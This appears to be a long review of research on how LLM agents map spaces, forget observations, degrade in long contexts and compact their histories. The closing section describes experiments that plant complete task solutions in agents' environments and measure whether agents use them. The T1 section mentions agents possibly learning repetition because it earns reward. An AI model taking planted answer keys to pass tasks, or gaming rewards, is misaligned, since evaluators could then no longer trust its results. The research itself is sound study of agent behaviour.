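La Malfa, Alon and colleagues (2026), in *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide*, measure forgetting more directly and on newer models. Their agents explore simulated homes, offices, clinics and schools during an evacuation alarm and choose the safest room for people to gather in. Every ten steps, the researchers copy the conversation, ask for the whole map in the copy, and then discard the copy so that the request doesn't affect the exploration. This lets them separate objects the model never wrote down correctly from those it wrote down and later lost. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at some point recorded 55% of the objects it had clearly seen, and 76% of those were still in its final map. GPT-6 Sol kept 85% of what it had recorded, and Gemini 4 Argon kept 97%.

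For Claude Sonnet 5.5, failing to record an object was a bigger problem than forgetting it. When a program stored the map between steps, the model's final map contained 77% of the objects it had seen, up from 43%. But the model also stopped exploring earlier, and saw 57% of the objects instead of 78%. La Malfa and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and set it low for Gemini 4 Argon, so all three might do better in ordinary use.

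### Moving the furniture

In the last part of *Theory of Space*, the researchers move or turn four objects after the agent has finished exploring. The agent keeps its history, explores again, and has to report what changed.

With text, both models found nearly all the changes, scoring about 98% or more. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 68.0% for moved objects and 14.3% for turned ones, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.5% and 23.9%. These are F1 scores, which penalise both missed changes and false alarms. With images, the models also kept exploring after the last changed object had come into view, GPT-5.2 for 6.2 more steps on average and Gemini 3 Pro for 3.2. With text, both stopped within about half a step.

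Zhang and colleagues use the term "belief inertia" for the pull of an outdated belief. For a moved object, let v be the arrow from its new true position to where the agent used to believe it was, and let e be the arrow from the new true position to where the agent now believes it is. The inertia is

s = cos(e, v) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is how far the agent has shifted its belief, and σ is its typical error for objects that did not move. The cosine is 1 if the remaining error points straight back at the old place. The second factor is close to 1 if the agent has hardly changed its mind.

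Suppose a lamp stood at square 6 of a corridor, the agent knew this, the researchers moved the lamp to square 0, and σ is one square. An agent that now puts the lamp at square 5 has shifted its belief by one square, so its inertia is 1 × e^(−0.5), or 0.61. An agent that puts the lamp at square 1 is also wrong in the direction of the old place, but it has shifted its belief by five squares, so its inertia is almost zero. Errors in random directions should average out to about zero. For an object that was turned, the inertia is 1 if the agent gives the same facing as before and 0 otherwise.

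| | Inertia of position | Inertia of facing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, images | 34.7% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 14.4% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2, text | 12.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 5.7% | 7.9% |

The figures for facing are the weakest evidence, although they look the most alarming. An agent that couldn't make out which way a chair faced, and sensibly kept its earlier answer, would score 100% for inertia. Since GPT-5.2 got the facing of new objects right only about a third of the time, much of its "inertia" may come from misperceiving the objects. In the text version, where the observation states the facing outright, the inertia nearly disappears, which supports this reading.

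The position figures are better evidence because σ accounts for the agent's ordinary errors. GPT-5.2's 34.7% shows a definite bias towards the old positions, but this did limited harm to its map. After the second exploration, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both placed the changed objects about as accurately as they had placed objects in general on their first maps. GPT-5.2 scored 42.9% for the changed objects, compared with 42.0% on its first map, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 63.1%, compared with 62.5%. However, the first-map scores include a penalty for objects the models had not yet seen.

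Other researchers have found similar behaviour in different settings. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) asks trained agents about a fact before an action, after the action, and after the observation that follows. In the case it analyses, the agent became confident of something false as soon as it had acted, and the observation barely corrected it. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes the commands for an agent's tools partway through a job and counts how often the agent tries one that no longer works. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 2.33 times per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. Some of these failed calls are probably unavoidable, since they may be how an agent discovers the change. A persistent memory usually reduced failed calls, but with Claude Sonnet 4.5 they rose from 2.38 to 2.76 per task, perhaps because the memory preserved the outdated commands.

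An agent can also keep a wrong belief because of what it chooses to look at. *ESI-Bench* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to decide whether an object was a cupboard or a piano. It guessed cupboard, moved backward and to the left, and became more confident without seeking a view that could have proved it wrong. People in the same study tended to look for such views. On questions about changes that happened out of sight, GPT-5 scored 51.4% when it explored on its own and 77.0% when given a suitable set of views. It therefore missed many changes because it had looked in the wrong places.

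### Does the model use the map it writes?

A model that writes a map on request may not use it to answer questions. It might instead answer from its original observations, in which case an error that appears in the map at step twelve need not mean that the model has lost the correct information.

Zhang and colleagues ran three checks. First, the 95% score with a correct map shows that the map format can hold the information the questions require. Second, the model's scores fell slightly when it wrote its own map before answering, from which they infer that the model's belief is richer than the map it writes. Third, they correlated the map's correctness with performance on the questions. With images, the correlation was 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro, and with text it was 0.42 and 0.47. Map correctness is thus associated with about 17% to 42% of the variation in performance.

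These results justify using the maps to look for likely faults, which is all that Zhang and colleagues claim. The results don't show that errors in the map cause errors in the answers, since a confusing layout, for example, could cause both. A stronger test would change one entry in the model's belief and check whether the related answers change too. That is hard to do from outside the model, but researchers who read beliefs from a network's activations have tried to do it inside the network.

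La Malfa and colleagues ran a related test on maps that a program supplied in the prompt. They swapped the names of the room the agent had chosen and another room, left the objects, doors and image unchanged, and asked for the decision again. The three commercial models switched to the room that now had the chosen name in 22% of runs, compared with 5% when the researchers repeated the original prompt. Gemini 4 Argon showed no such effect. When the researchers removed the names, the three models kept their original choice 73% of the time, nearly as often as with the original prompt (77%). The models evidently used the objects on the map, but a label such as "kitchen" could outweigh them.

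### Results for later models

The models in *Theory of Space* date from late 2025. Later benchmarks use different rooms and questions, so their scores are not directly comparable. Several also distinguish exploring from understanding.

In *ESI-Bench*, which shares several authors with *Theory of Space*, how much of the error comes from gathering information and how much from understanding it depends heavily on the question. When asked whether one object would fit inside another, GPT-5 scored 42.5% with its own exploration and 95.0% with ideal views, so nearly all of its loss came from gathering. It scored 26.0% either way on whether three objects formed a particular shape, such as an equilateral triangle, because it usually could not judge the shape even from ideal views.

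*SpatialScout* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from *Theory of Space*, has agents map a simulated home in three dimensions. The agent controls a camera and has a tool for calculating positions from several views. It submits coordinates for 30 to 40 objects and can revise them as it goes. The score is the overlap between each object's true box and a copy of that box centred on the agent's estimate. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 41.7% and GPT-6 Astra 33.2%.

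Those figures sound worse than they are, because even small position errors reduce overlap sharply. A mug mapped half its width away from its true position scores at most one-third. In one scene, Claude Opus 5.5 located all 35 objects with an average error of 7 centimetres, but its overlap was 53%. Its map was probably accurate enough for finding most things in a room, but not for picking up a small one without looking.

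*Seeking in Space*, from November 2026, is the closest successor to the active and passive comparison. Models move between real photographs of a room and answer questions about distances and directions. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 68.7% when it explored for itself and 89.7% when the researchers showed it every view along an ideal route. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.0% and 85.6%, respectively.

With losses divided as before but measured against 100%, GPT-6.1 Sol lost 21.0 points in gathering and 10.3 in comprehension, while Claude Opus 5.5 lost 11.6 and 14.4. However, 5.6 of Claude Opus 5.5's 14.4 points came from questions that nobody could have answered, because the researchers had removed every view of the object concerned. The correct response was to say that the question couldn't be answered, but even after the ideal route, Claude Opus 5.5 did this for only 9 of 63 such questions. Excluding these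 questions, both models lost more in gathering than in comprehension, whereas GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro lost more in comprehension when working with images.

This loss may reflect the limit on which images the model could see, as well as how it gathered information. The exploring model kept only its first image and the eight most recent ones, while the model on the ideal route saw every image at once. The researchers estimated the effect of this limit using images from a random walk. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61.8% when it could see all of them and 43.2% when it could see only the first and the last eight. That 18.6-point drop is almost as large as the 21.0 points it lost by exploring for itself.

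A model's map can become much less accurate when images drop out of its context window. When researchers asked GPT-6.1 Terra to locate objects it had seen, it correctly placed 91.4% of those whose images were still in context, but only 14.6% of the rest.

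## How language-model agents use long contexts

An agent can't look back at an observation that has dropped out of its context window. A larger window lets it keep more observations, and several current models can take in a million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 words of English. But a developer who advertises a window of that size is promising only that the text will fit. The model may still be unable to recite the relevant part on request, and even if it can, it may not reason with that part as well as it would if it had received nothing else.

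Context rot, the decline in a model's performance as its input grows longer, can affect the model's ability to recite information from the input, to reason with it, or both. When an agent's history is its only memory, it has in effect forgotten any earlier observation it can't recite. If it can recite the observation but can't reason with it, it has all the facts but fails to integrate them.

### Needles in haystacks

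The best-known early test is the needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt popularised in 2023. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text, such as essays by the programmer Paul Graham, and asks the model about that sentence. In the same year, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models were more likely to overlook information in the middle of a long input than at either end.

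Newer models soon had nearly perfect scores on needle tests, but the question and the needle usually share several words, so the model can find the sentence by matching them. NoLiMa, a benchmark from 2025, avoids this overlap. One question might be which character has been to Helsinki, when the only relevant sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so answering requires knowing which city the museum is in. Models do much worse on such questions as the text gets longer. The score doesn't show whether a model that fails didn't find the sentence or found it and missed the connection.

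### Reciting a problem without solving it

To distinguish reciting from reasoning, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested both on the same problems in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. Each prompt contains evidence, filler and a question. The evidence comes first and in one piece, which should make it as easy as possible to find. In the simplest task, the evidence gives the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three of them. The other tasks are school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and short programming problems.

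In one run, the model recites the evidence and the question, and any difference from the original counts as a failure. In a separate run, it solves the problem without reciting anything first. With essays as filler and 30,000 tokens in total, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems exactly, but its accuracy on all 1,000 fell by 24.2%. The 30 failed recitations can account for at most 3 percentage points of that drop.

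In one of their examples of this failure, the model must find x3, given that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. Without filler, it answers 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it works out that x2 is 100, but three steps later it outputs that it has no value for x2 and can't answer.

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces. Both open models they tested, Llama and Mistral-7B, still did worse on every task, losing 7 to 48 points with 30,000 spaces. When they put all the spaces before the evidence and the question directly after it, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

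The strictest control masked the filler. A language model produces each token by weighing the earlier ones, a process called attention, and masked tokens get no weight. The model could therefore attend only to the evidence and the question. The only difference from the short version was that these were now 30,000 positions apart.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, masked filler | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, masked filler |
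|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Exam questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The masking result also answers an objection to the recitation scores, which is that a model able to recite a passage when told to might not look for it while solving a problem. That could explain some of the losses with essays, but it poorly explains the losses when there is nothing else to attend to. Du and colleagues relate the losses to earlier work that attributes such effects to training, during which models see some positions much more often than others.

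The evidence for larger models is mixed. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o still added the variables perfectly but lost 7.0 points in mathematics, 1.0 on the exam questions and 3.1 in programming. Gemini 2.0 lost a few points on two tasks and gained 6.2 in mathematics. A Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on the exam questions. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer, which is a different fault from reasoning badly. Du and colleagues also didn't score recitation for these three models, because they sometimes refused to recite from a long input. The claim that performance falls despite perfect retrieval therefore rests on two small models.

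One way to reduce the harm done by a long context is to have the model recite the relevant text first, then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only that text and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score in mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised the score without filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so some of the benefit doesn't come from shortening the prompt. For GPT-4o, on questions about collections of documents, the largest gain was 4 points. The method works only if the model can pick out what matters before it starts to reason, which is easy when all the evidence is in one block but much harder when it is spread over an agent's hundred tool calls.

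### From eighteen older models to the current ones

Chroma, a company that builds retrieval software, covers more models in less depth in *Context Rot* (2025). It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on several simple tasks, varying the input length while keeping the difficulty fixed. Every model became less reliable as the input grew longer. Reliability fell faster when the needle (the passage containing the answer) was less similar in meaning to the question, although the better models handled the same pairs well in short texts. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Chroma found no notable effect of the needle's position.

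Similar-looking sentences lowered scores more than unrelated text did. In one test, the needle gave the best writing tip from a college classmate, and the haystack also held a tip from a college professor and a classmate's worst advice. One such distractor lowered scores, and four lowered them further. In these cases, the GPT models tended to give a confident wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to reply that the text contained no answer. Surprisingly, all 18 models did better on average when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences, a result for which they offer no firm explanation.

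They also asked 306 questions about chat histories. One version of the prompt contained the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, and the other only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did better with the short version, and letting them reason at length reduced the gap but didn't close it. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history didn't include the dates. This comparison is closer to ordinary use than Du and colleagues' test, but it can't separate reciting from reasoning, because the long version requires both.

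Models can also fail at recitation itself when the passage is long. In another task, the model had to copy a single word repeated up to 10,000 times, with one slightly different word somewhere in the sequence. Every model's accuracy fell as the sequence got longer, and some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's copies turned into unrelated text.

Newer models have overtaken all of these, and retrieval has improved very quickly. In MRCR, a common retrieval test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third of eight. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at 76% on the eight-request version with a million tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro at 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens. Later in the year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that its model scored 96.3% over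 the same range and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. That model already has a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

MRCR mostly tests recitation. GraphWalks demands more, because the model receives a long list of links between nodes and has to work out which nodes can be reached from a starting point. Agentpedia, quoting Anthropic's figures, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. A longer input also means a larger, harder network, so length may not explain the whole drop. On an easier GraphWalks question, which asks only for the nodes that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. This suggests that it could find individual links at that length and lost most of its points when it had to follow many of them.

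The best models can therefore recite almost anything in a very long input. It is less clear how much worse they reason as the input gets longer, because neither benchmark includes the same problem at different lengths, as the tests by Du and colleagues did.

### Keeping track over many steps

An agent's history consists of hundreds of small exchanges, each of which may change what the earlier ones imply, unlike an essay with a sentence hidden in it. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) imitates such a history with a guessing game. The environment picks a hidden Pokémon, and each round adds a search, its results, a guess and feedback to the log. The feedback on a wrong guess shows which attributes match and whether each number is too high or too low. A program generates the logs, which run from 32,000 to 4 million tokens, and the model then answers questions about them. Because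 the model doesn't choose the searches or guesses, a wrong answer can't be the result of poor exploration.

The logs come in two formats of about the same total length. In the concise format, the search tool returns only the items that meet all the conditions, so it takes hundreds of short rounds to fill the log. In the verbose format, the tool returns a full list for every condition, so there are fewer rounds, each with a large block of machine-written text. For each question, Fang and colleagues also measured the span, the number of tokens a model has to go through to collect the evidence. These are GPT-4.1's results with logs of 128,000 tokens:

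| Log format | Question about | Span in tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | Search results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Verbose | Search results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

At a fixed length, accuracy varied between 25% and 68%. GPT-4.1 did better on questions about the feedback when there were fewer rounds to track, even though the log was full of bulky search results it didn't need. When the answer was in those results, their bulk made the task harder. Accuracy fell as the span grew, but four averages can't establish that span is the cause, because questions about search results also involve different tasks, such as giving exact positions in a list.

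For the hardest question, the model must name the hidden item by combining all the feedback. GPT-4.1 did this in 30% to 40% of shorter logs. Fang and colleagues then replaced every name and attribute with a code, such as "Item_84" for a Pokémon, but kept the game's logic the same. Nearly every model's score dropped to almost zero. Much of the models' success had evidently come from prior knowledge of Pokémon, and a tester who used only the familiar names would have overestimated how well they tracked the state of the game.

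Adding a memory system mostly did not help, as in the text worlds of the Task-to-Quiz test. Fang and colleagues suggest this is because every piece of feedback is a premise for working out the answer, so a memory that keeps most of the feedback can still leave the answer undetermined. The same reasoning applies well beyond this game.

In a natural history, more steps also mean more text, and either could be what wears an agent down. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tries to pull them apart. The starting point is a simple model of long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, independently of the others, and a task needs H steps in a row, it succeeds with probability

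P = r^H

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish 81% of 4-step tasks, 44% of 16-step tasks and 19% of 32-step tasks. Mittal tested nine models, most of them small or old by now, on tasks such as updating account balances or applying a series of edits to a short string. Mittal gave the same instructions in three ways and measured how quickly success declined with each when the number of steps doubled.

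| How the instructions arrive | Fall in the odds of success per doubling |
|---|---|
| One per turn, with the full history | 36% |
| One per turn, with a shortened history | 50% |
| All in one prompt | 33% |

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. One doubling would reduce that rate to about 72% with the full history and 67% with the shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, rather than length. Shortening the history made the decline steeper, while putting everything into one prompt lowered success throughout but left the decline about as steep.

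The evidence that steps matter is good, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length. Shortening the history also removed some of the agent's own earlier work. A test of length alone would hold the steps fixed and add filler, as Du and colleagues did, and they found that length did matter for models of this size. This suggests that steps and length can both hurt performance, and that removing the agent's working can do more harm than the extra length would have.

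In another task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one node after another. DeepSeek-V3 reached the end every time with chains of two or four hops, 67% of the time with eight and 27% with sixteen. No model did better than 33% at sixteen. The smallest Qwen model scored 7% at four hops and 33% at sixteen, so the individual figures are noisy. The simple formula also ignores dependence between steps. Accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, and one early mistake in a balance makes every later balance that depends on it wrong. In 21% of runs, the agent gave at least one reply that the software couldn't read as a valid action, so some failures had nothing to do with memory.

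### Searches that stop too soon

Agents that search the web build up long histories in real use, and they fail in a way that none of these tests would detect. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, ran four large open models on questions that take many searches to answer. They sorted the runs by how they ended:

- Giving up: the agent reports that it can't find the answer.
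- Uncertain answer: it answers, but its reasoning admits that some of the clues don't fit or remain unchecked.
- Confident answer: it answers and believes that every clue fits.
- No answer: it runs out of context or reaches the limit of 100 turns.

A separate language model sorted the runs and agreed with human experts on 98.7% of a sample of 300. The runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online, ended as follows.

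| Model | Correct | Confident and wrong | Uncertain and wrong | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 35.0% | 11.6% | 33.6% | 19.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8% | 8.0% | 19.6% | 38.6% |
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6% | 10.6% | 26.2% | 18.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0% | 10.6% | 48.2% | 5.2% |

None of these runs ended because the agent filled its context window. Qwen3.5 has a window of 256,000 tokens and was allowed 100 turns, but it stopped after an average of 22 tool calls. Between 45% and 58% of the runs ended in what Xia and colleagues call "inconclusive search failures", in which the agent either gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer.

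For one question, the agent had to name the 2005 governor of a state that has the lowest population density in its country, shares its state bird with another state and has a border of over 800 kilometres with a neighbour. The state was in India, but the agent assumed that the country was the United States and settled on Alaska. It noticed that Alaska shares neither its bird nor a border with another state, and wondered whether it had misread the question. It then named Alaska's governor anyway, reasoning that the question contained mistakes.

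In all four models, accuracy fell sharply as runs got longer. Question difficulty could explain this, since hard questions take longer and agents get more of them wrong. Xia and colleagues therefore looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in at least four of five attempts. When the model failed on one of these, the run still often ended inconclusively, so the agent had sometimes stopped on a question it could answer. They also labelled every step at which the agent was making no progress. Runs were more likely to end inconclusively if they were longer or had a larger share of these steps, and each pattern held among runs that were similar on the other measure.

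They think a record of failed attempts pushes the model towards stopping. Telling the agent to keep searching, which left that record in its context window, had almost no effect. After up to two such messages, Qwen3.5's rate of inconclusive failures went from 53.4% to 53.0%, and GLM-4.7's from 58.2% to 57.8%.

### Shortening and splitting the history

Changing the history worked much better. Once the earlier history reaches a set length, context compaction replaces it with a summary. Trimming deletes old tool outputs and keeps the rest. A third approach uses sub-agents, copies of the main agent that each handle part of the search in their own context window and return only a short result. Qwen3.5's results on BrowseComp show the effect of each approach.

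| Method | Correct | Inconclusive failure | No answer | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 21.7 |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |
| Trimming, plus a summary at 32,000 tokens | 48.2% | 16.2% | 17.6% | 46.8 |
| Sub-agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 |

Sub-agents raised the share of correct answers by 19 points, a large gain without changing the model. Inconclusive failures fell by 47 points, but runs with no answer rose from zero to 30.4%. Of the searches that would otherwise have ended inconclusively, more hit the 100-turn limit than found the answer. The agents also made more than twice as many tool calls. Xia and colleagues accordingly describe all these methods as ways of getting a model to do more work, a more modest claim than saying they repair its reasoning.

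Changing the length at which compaction starts gives similar results. When compaction started at 64,000 tokens instead of 32,000, inconclusive failures rose from 2.4% to 20.2% and runs with no answer fell from 38.0% to 16.0%. Accuracy went from 46.6% to 45.0%, which is within the normal variation between runs. Earlier compaction mostly made agents that would have given up run out of turns instead.

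The best method depends on the model. GLM-4.7 scored 44.0% on BrowseComp with sub-agents and 49.0% with plain compaction. On a version of the benchmark with a fixed collection of documents, it scored 65.6% with its full history, 71.2% with sub-agents and 80.2% when it kept the tool outputs from only its last three turns. Sub-agents help only if the main agent can divide the work sensibly, and Xia and colleagues suggest that GLM-4.7 is weaker at this.

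Another approach is to run the agent several times from scratch, without changing its history. With a majority vote over eight independent runs per question, Qwen3.5 scored 52.7% on BrowseComp. When the vote excluded runs in which the agent had given up or expressed doubt, the score rose to 62.3%. This takes around 170 tool calls per question. The improvement shows that the agent's doubts helped identify wrong answers.

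These models are no longer among the best. OpenAI lists BrowseComp scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, so the best agents can't be giving up on half the questions. Xia and colleagues left such models out because developers usually hide these models' reasoning, and an observer can't tell an uncertain answer from a confident one without it.

A shorter history helped these agents and harmed Mittal's, probably because of what was removed. Most of a long search consists of dead ends, so an agent can forget the text of forty useless web pages with little harm. In a sequence of account updates, every step affects the final balance, so a summary that omits one is wrong.

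### What a summary can lose

Compaction is risky because the agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. Suppose a coding agent tries to fix a failing download by raising a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds. The download still fails, and the log shows that the server closes every connection after 20 seconds. The summary records only that a longer time limit didn't work. The next time the download fails, the agent may well try 120 seconds, because it has lost the observation that explained why the longer limit failed. A summary can also drop an instruction, as apparently happened to an agent that was clearing out an email inbox.

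The paper *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare account of compaction failing on a large scale. Tencent and its partners trained the T1 model to work in a Linux terminal, on tasks that can take more than 300 tool calls. During one training run, the system requested summaries that were too long for the space it had set aside, and 98.3% of the attempts to write a full summary failed. After each failure, the system used a short fragment of the history instead.

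The agents then repeated work they had already finished. The average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more runs hit their time limit. The cause was a configuration error, so the results don't show how well a successful summary would have worked. Despite the error, training kept producing runs and rewards, and the model kept learning from decisions it had made with most of its memory missing.

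Yang and colleagues warn that a rising number of turns is easy to misread. The agent may be doing more useful work, it may have learned to repeat itself because repetition earns a reward, or it may have forgotten what it did. If it has forgotten, penalising long runs would address the wrong problem. The researchers recommend checking what the agent still remembers after each compaction and whether it repeats work whose results it has lost.

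Developers have begun to avoid relying on a single summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. In its coding tool, Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for requirements or test results missing from those notes. In the download example, the agent could find the 20-second cutoff in the old log, but it would first have to suspect that the log held something its notes did not.

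## Relevant information that agents find and ignore

When an agent overlooks something in a long history, it may have lost the observation, or it may never have recognised that the observation mattered. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (April 2026) tests the second possibility by placing a complete solution to the task in the agent's environment and recording what the agent does when it comes across the solution. The paper calls this method solution injection and uses it to measure environmental curiosity, the capability to recognise and investigate relevant but unexpected observations.

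### Leaving the answer in plain view

The researchers modified three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of jobs in a Linux terminal, such as processing data or administering a system, and SWE-Bench Verified consists of real bug reports that the agent must resolve by editing code. In both, the researchers put the solution in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. AppWorld consists of everyday chores, such as messaging friends, which the agent does by typing commands to simulated apps. There the researchers added a command to the help page that, according to its description, "returns the complete solution to this task".

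A run counts as a discovery if the file's name or the command's description appears in the agent's context window. It counts as an interaction if the agent issues any command that refers to the solution, for example to open the file or run it. Each model made ten attempts at every task. The discovery rate and the interaction rate are the shares of attempts in which each happened. The researchers also estimate the chance of at least one interaction in k attempts:

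interaction@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts, c is the number of those attempts that include an interaction, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The final score is the average over all tasks. If an agent interacted in 3 of 10 attempts at a task, interaction@1 for that task is 30% and interaction@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

Dividing one rate by the other gives the probability that an agent interacts with a solution it has discovered. The model gpt-oss-120b discovered the solution in 81.2% of its Terminal-Bench runs and interacted with it in 37.1%, so

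P(interaction | discovery) = 37.1 / 81.2 = 46%

| Benchmark | Model | Discovery | Interaction | Interaction, given discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| | Command A, fine-tuned | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| | Command A, fine-tuned | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
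| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| | Command A, fine-tuned | 90.8% | 6.3% | 6.9% |

In most runs, even under the best settings, gpt-oss-120b ignored the solutions it discovered. The researchers conclude that this is true of agents in general, but on Terminal-Bench the other two models interacted with the solution in nearly two-thirds of the runs in which they saw it.

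"Discovery" also means less on the first two benchmarks than it may seem to. An agent that lists a folder and sees solution.sh has seen only a name, and it can't tell whether the contents are right, or even concern its task, until it opens the file. On AppWorld the description removes that doubt, yet interaction was rarest there. (Discovery was nearly certain on AppWorld because the instructions told the agent to read the help page first.)

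The solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate by 11.4 points on Terminal-Bench, 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench Verified. When the researchers told the model to find and run the Terminal-Bench file, it interacted with it in 95% of runs and succeeded in 81.7%. It succeeded in 55.9% when it had to notice the file on its own.

### What makes agents look

More reasoning helped a lot on two of the benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 11.1% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37.1% at its highest. This was partly because it discovered the solution more often, but it also interacted with the solution in 46% of the runs where it discovered it, up from 18%. On SWE-Bench Verified, the interaction rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. On AppWorld, it stayed near zero at every setting.

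Instructions also made agents interact more often. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b interacted in 23% of Terminal-Bench runs. An instruction to explore first raised this to 29%, and adding an instruction to be curious raised it only to 30%. The most effective prompt required the agent to investigate every file it discovered before starting the task, and produced the 37.1% in the table. An agent that saw solution.sh in those runs without opening it was therefore also disobeying an instruction. The same prompt gave the best results on the unmodified benchmark, where success rose from 40.0% to 44.5%.

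Extra tools had the opposite effect. The researchers ran SWE-Bench Verified with a plain command line, and again with a special tool for editing files. The editor cut gpt-oss-120b's probability of interaction given discovery from 18% to 9% in one agent program and from 18% to 11% in another. They suspect that a model with a dedicated editor starts using it straight away instead of looking around. But the editor also improved the agents' performance, raising success on the unmodified benchmark from 5.8% to 50.8% in the first program. The researchers' claim that the most curious configurations also perform best therefore holds for their prompts but not for their tools.

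They also fine-tuned two versions of Command A Reasoning, one on a wide range of terminal tasks and the other only on AppWorld tasks. On AppWorld with injected solutions, the narrowly trained version succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%). But over ten attempts, it interacted with the solution at least once on only 26.9% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for the broadly trained version. On the unmodified AppWorld, the broadly trained version was slightly more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts (64.3% against 62.0%). The researchers interpret this as a sign that it tries a wider range of approaches, though a gap of about two points is weak evidence for that.

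They suggest the cause is training on successful runs in which every tool output fits the plan. A model trained this way learns to fetch what it needs for its next step and gets little practice at noticing anything else. They tried three further kinds of training to correct this, including one that removed files partway through a run and later put them back, but none raised the interaction rate. The exploration training that improved small models in text-based games had a different aim, which was to reward coverage.

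### Did the agents overlook the solution or refuse it?

An agent might choose not to use a file labelled as the solution because doing so looks like cheating, or because it suspects a trap. It would still have understood the file, and many developers would welcome its restraint.

To check for this, the researchers had GLM-4.7 read what the agents wrote in the three turns after each discovery and sort every run without an interaction into one of five categories. GLM-4.7 found no case in which either model it examined suspected a trap. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution in 50.0% of these runs, and in another 44.6% it mentioned the solution but did not plan to look at it. On SWE-Bench Verified, it never mentioned the solution in 96.8% of these runs. In one AppWorld run, the agent listed the available apps, including "solution", and went straight to searching the user's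 contacts.

This is good evidence against the trap explanation, but weaker evidence against the cheating one, because the judge had no category for concerns about cheating. If an agent had written that using the file would be dishonest, the judge would probably have chosen "prefers its own approach", which never exceeded 4.9%. It might also have chosen the much larger category for agents that mention the solution and do nothing about it. And a model trained to avoid answer keys might do so without writing anything about it.

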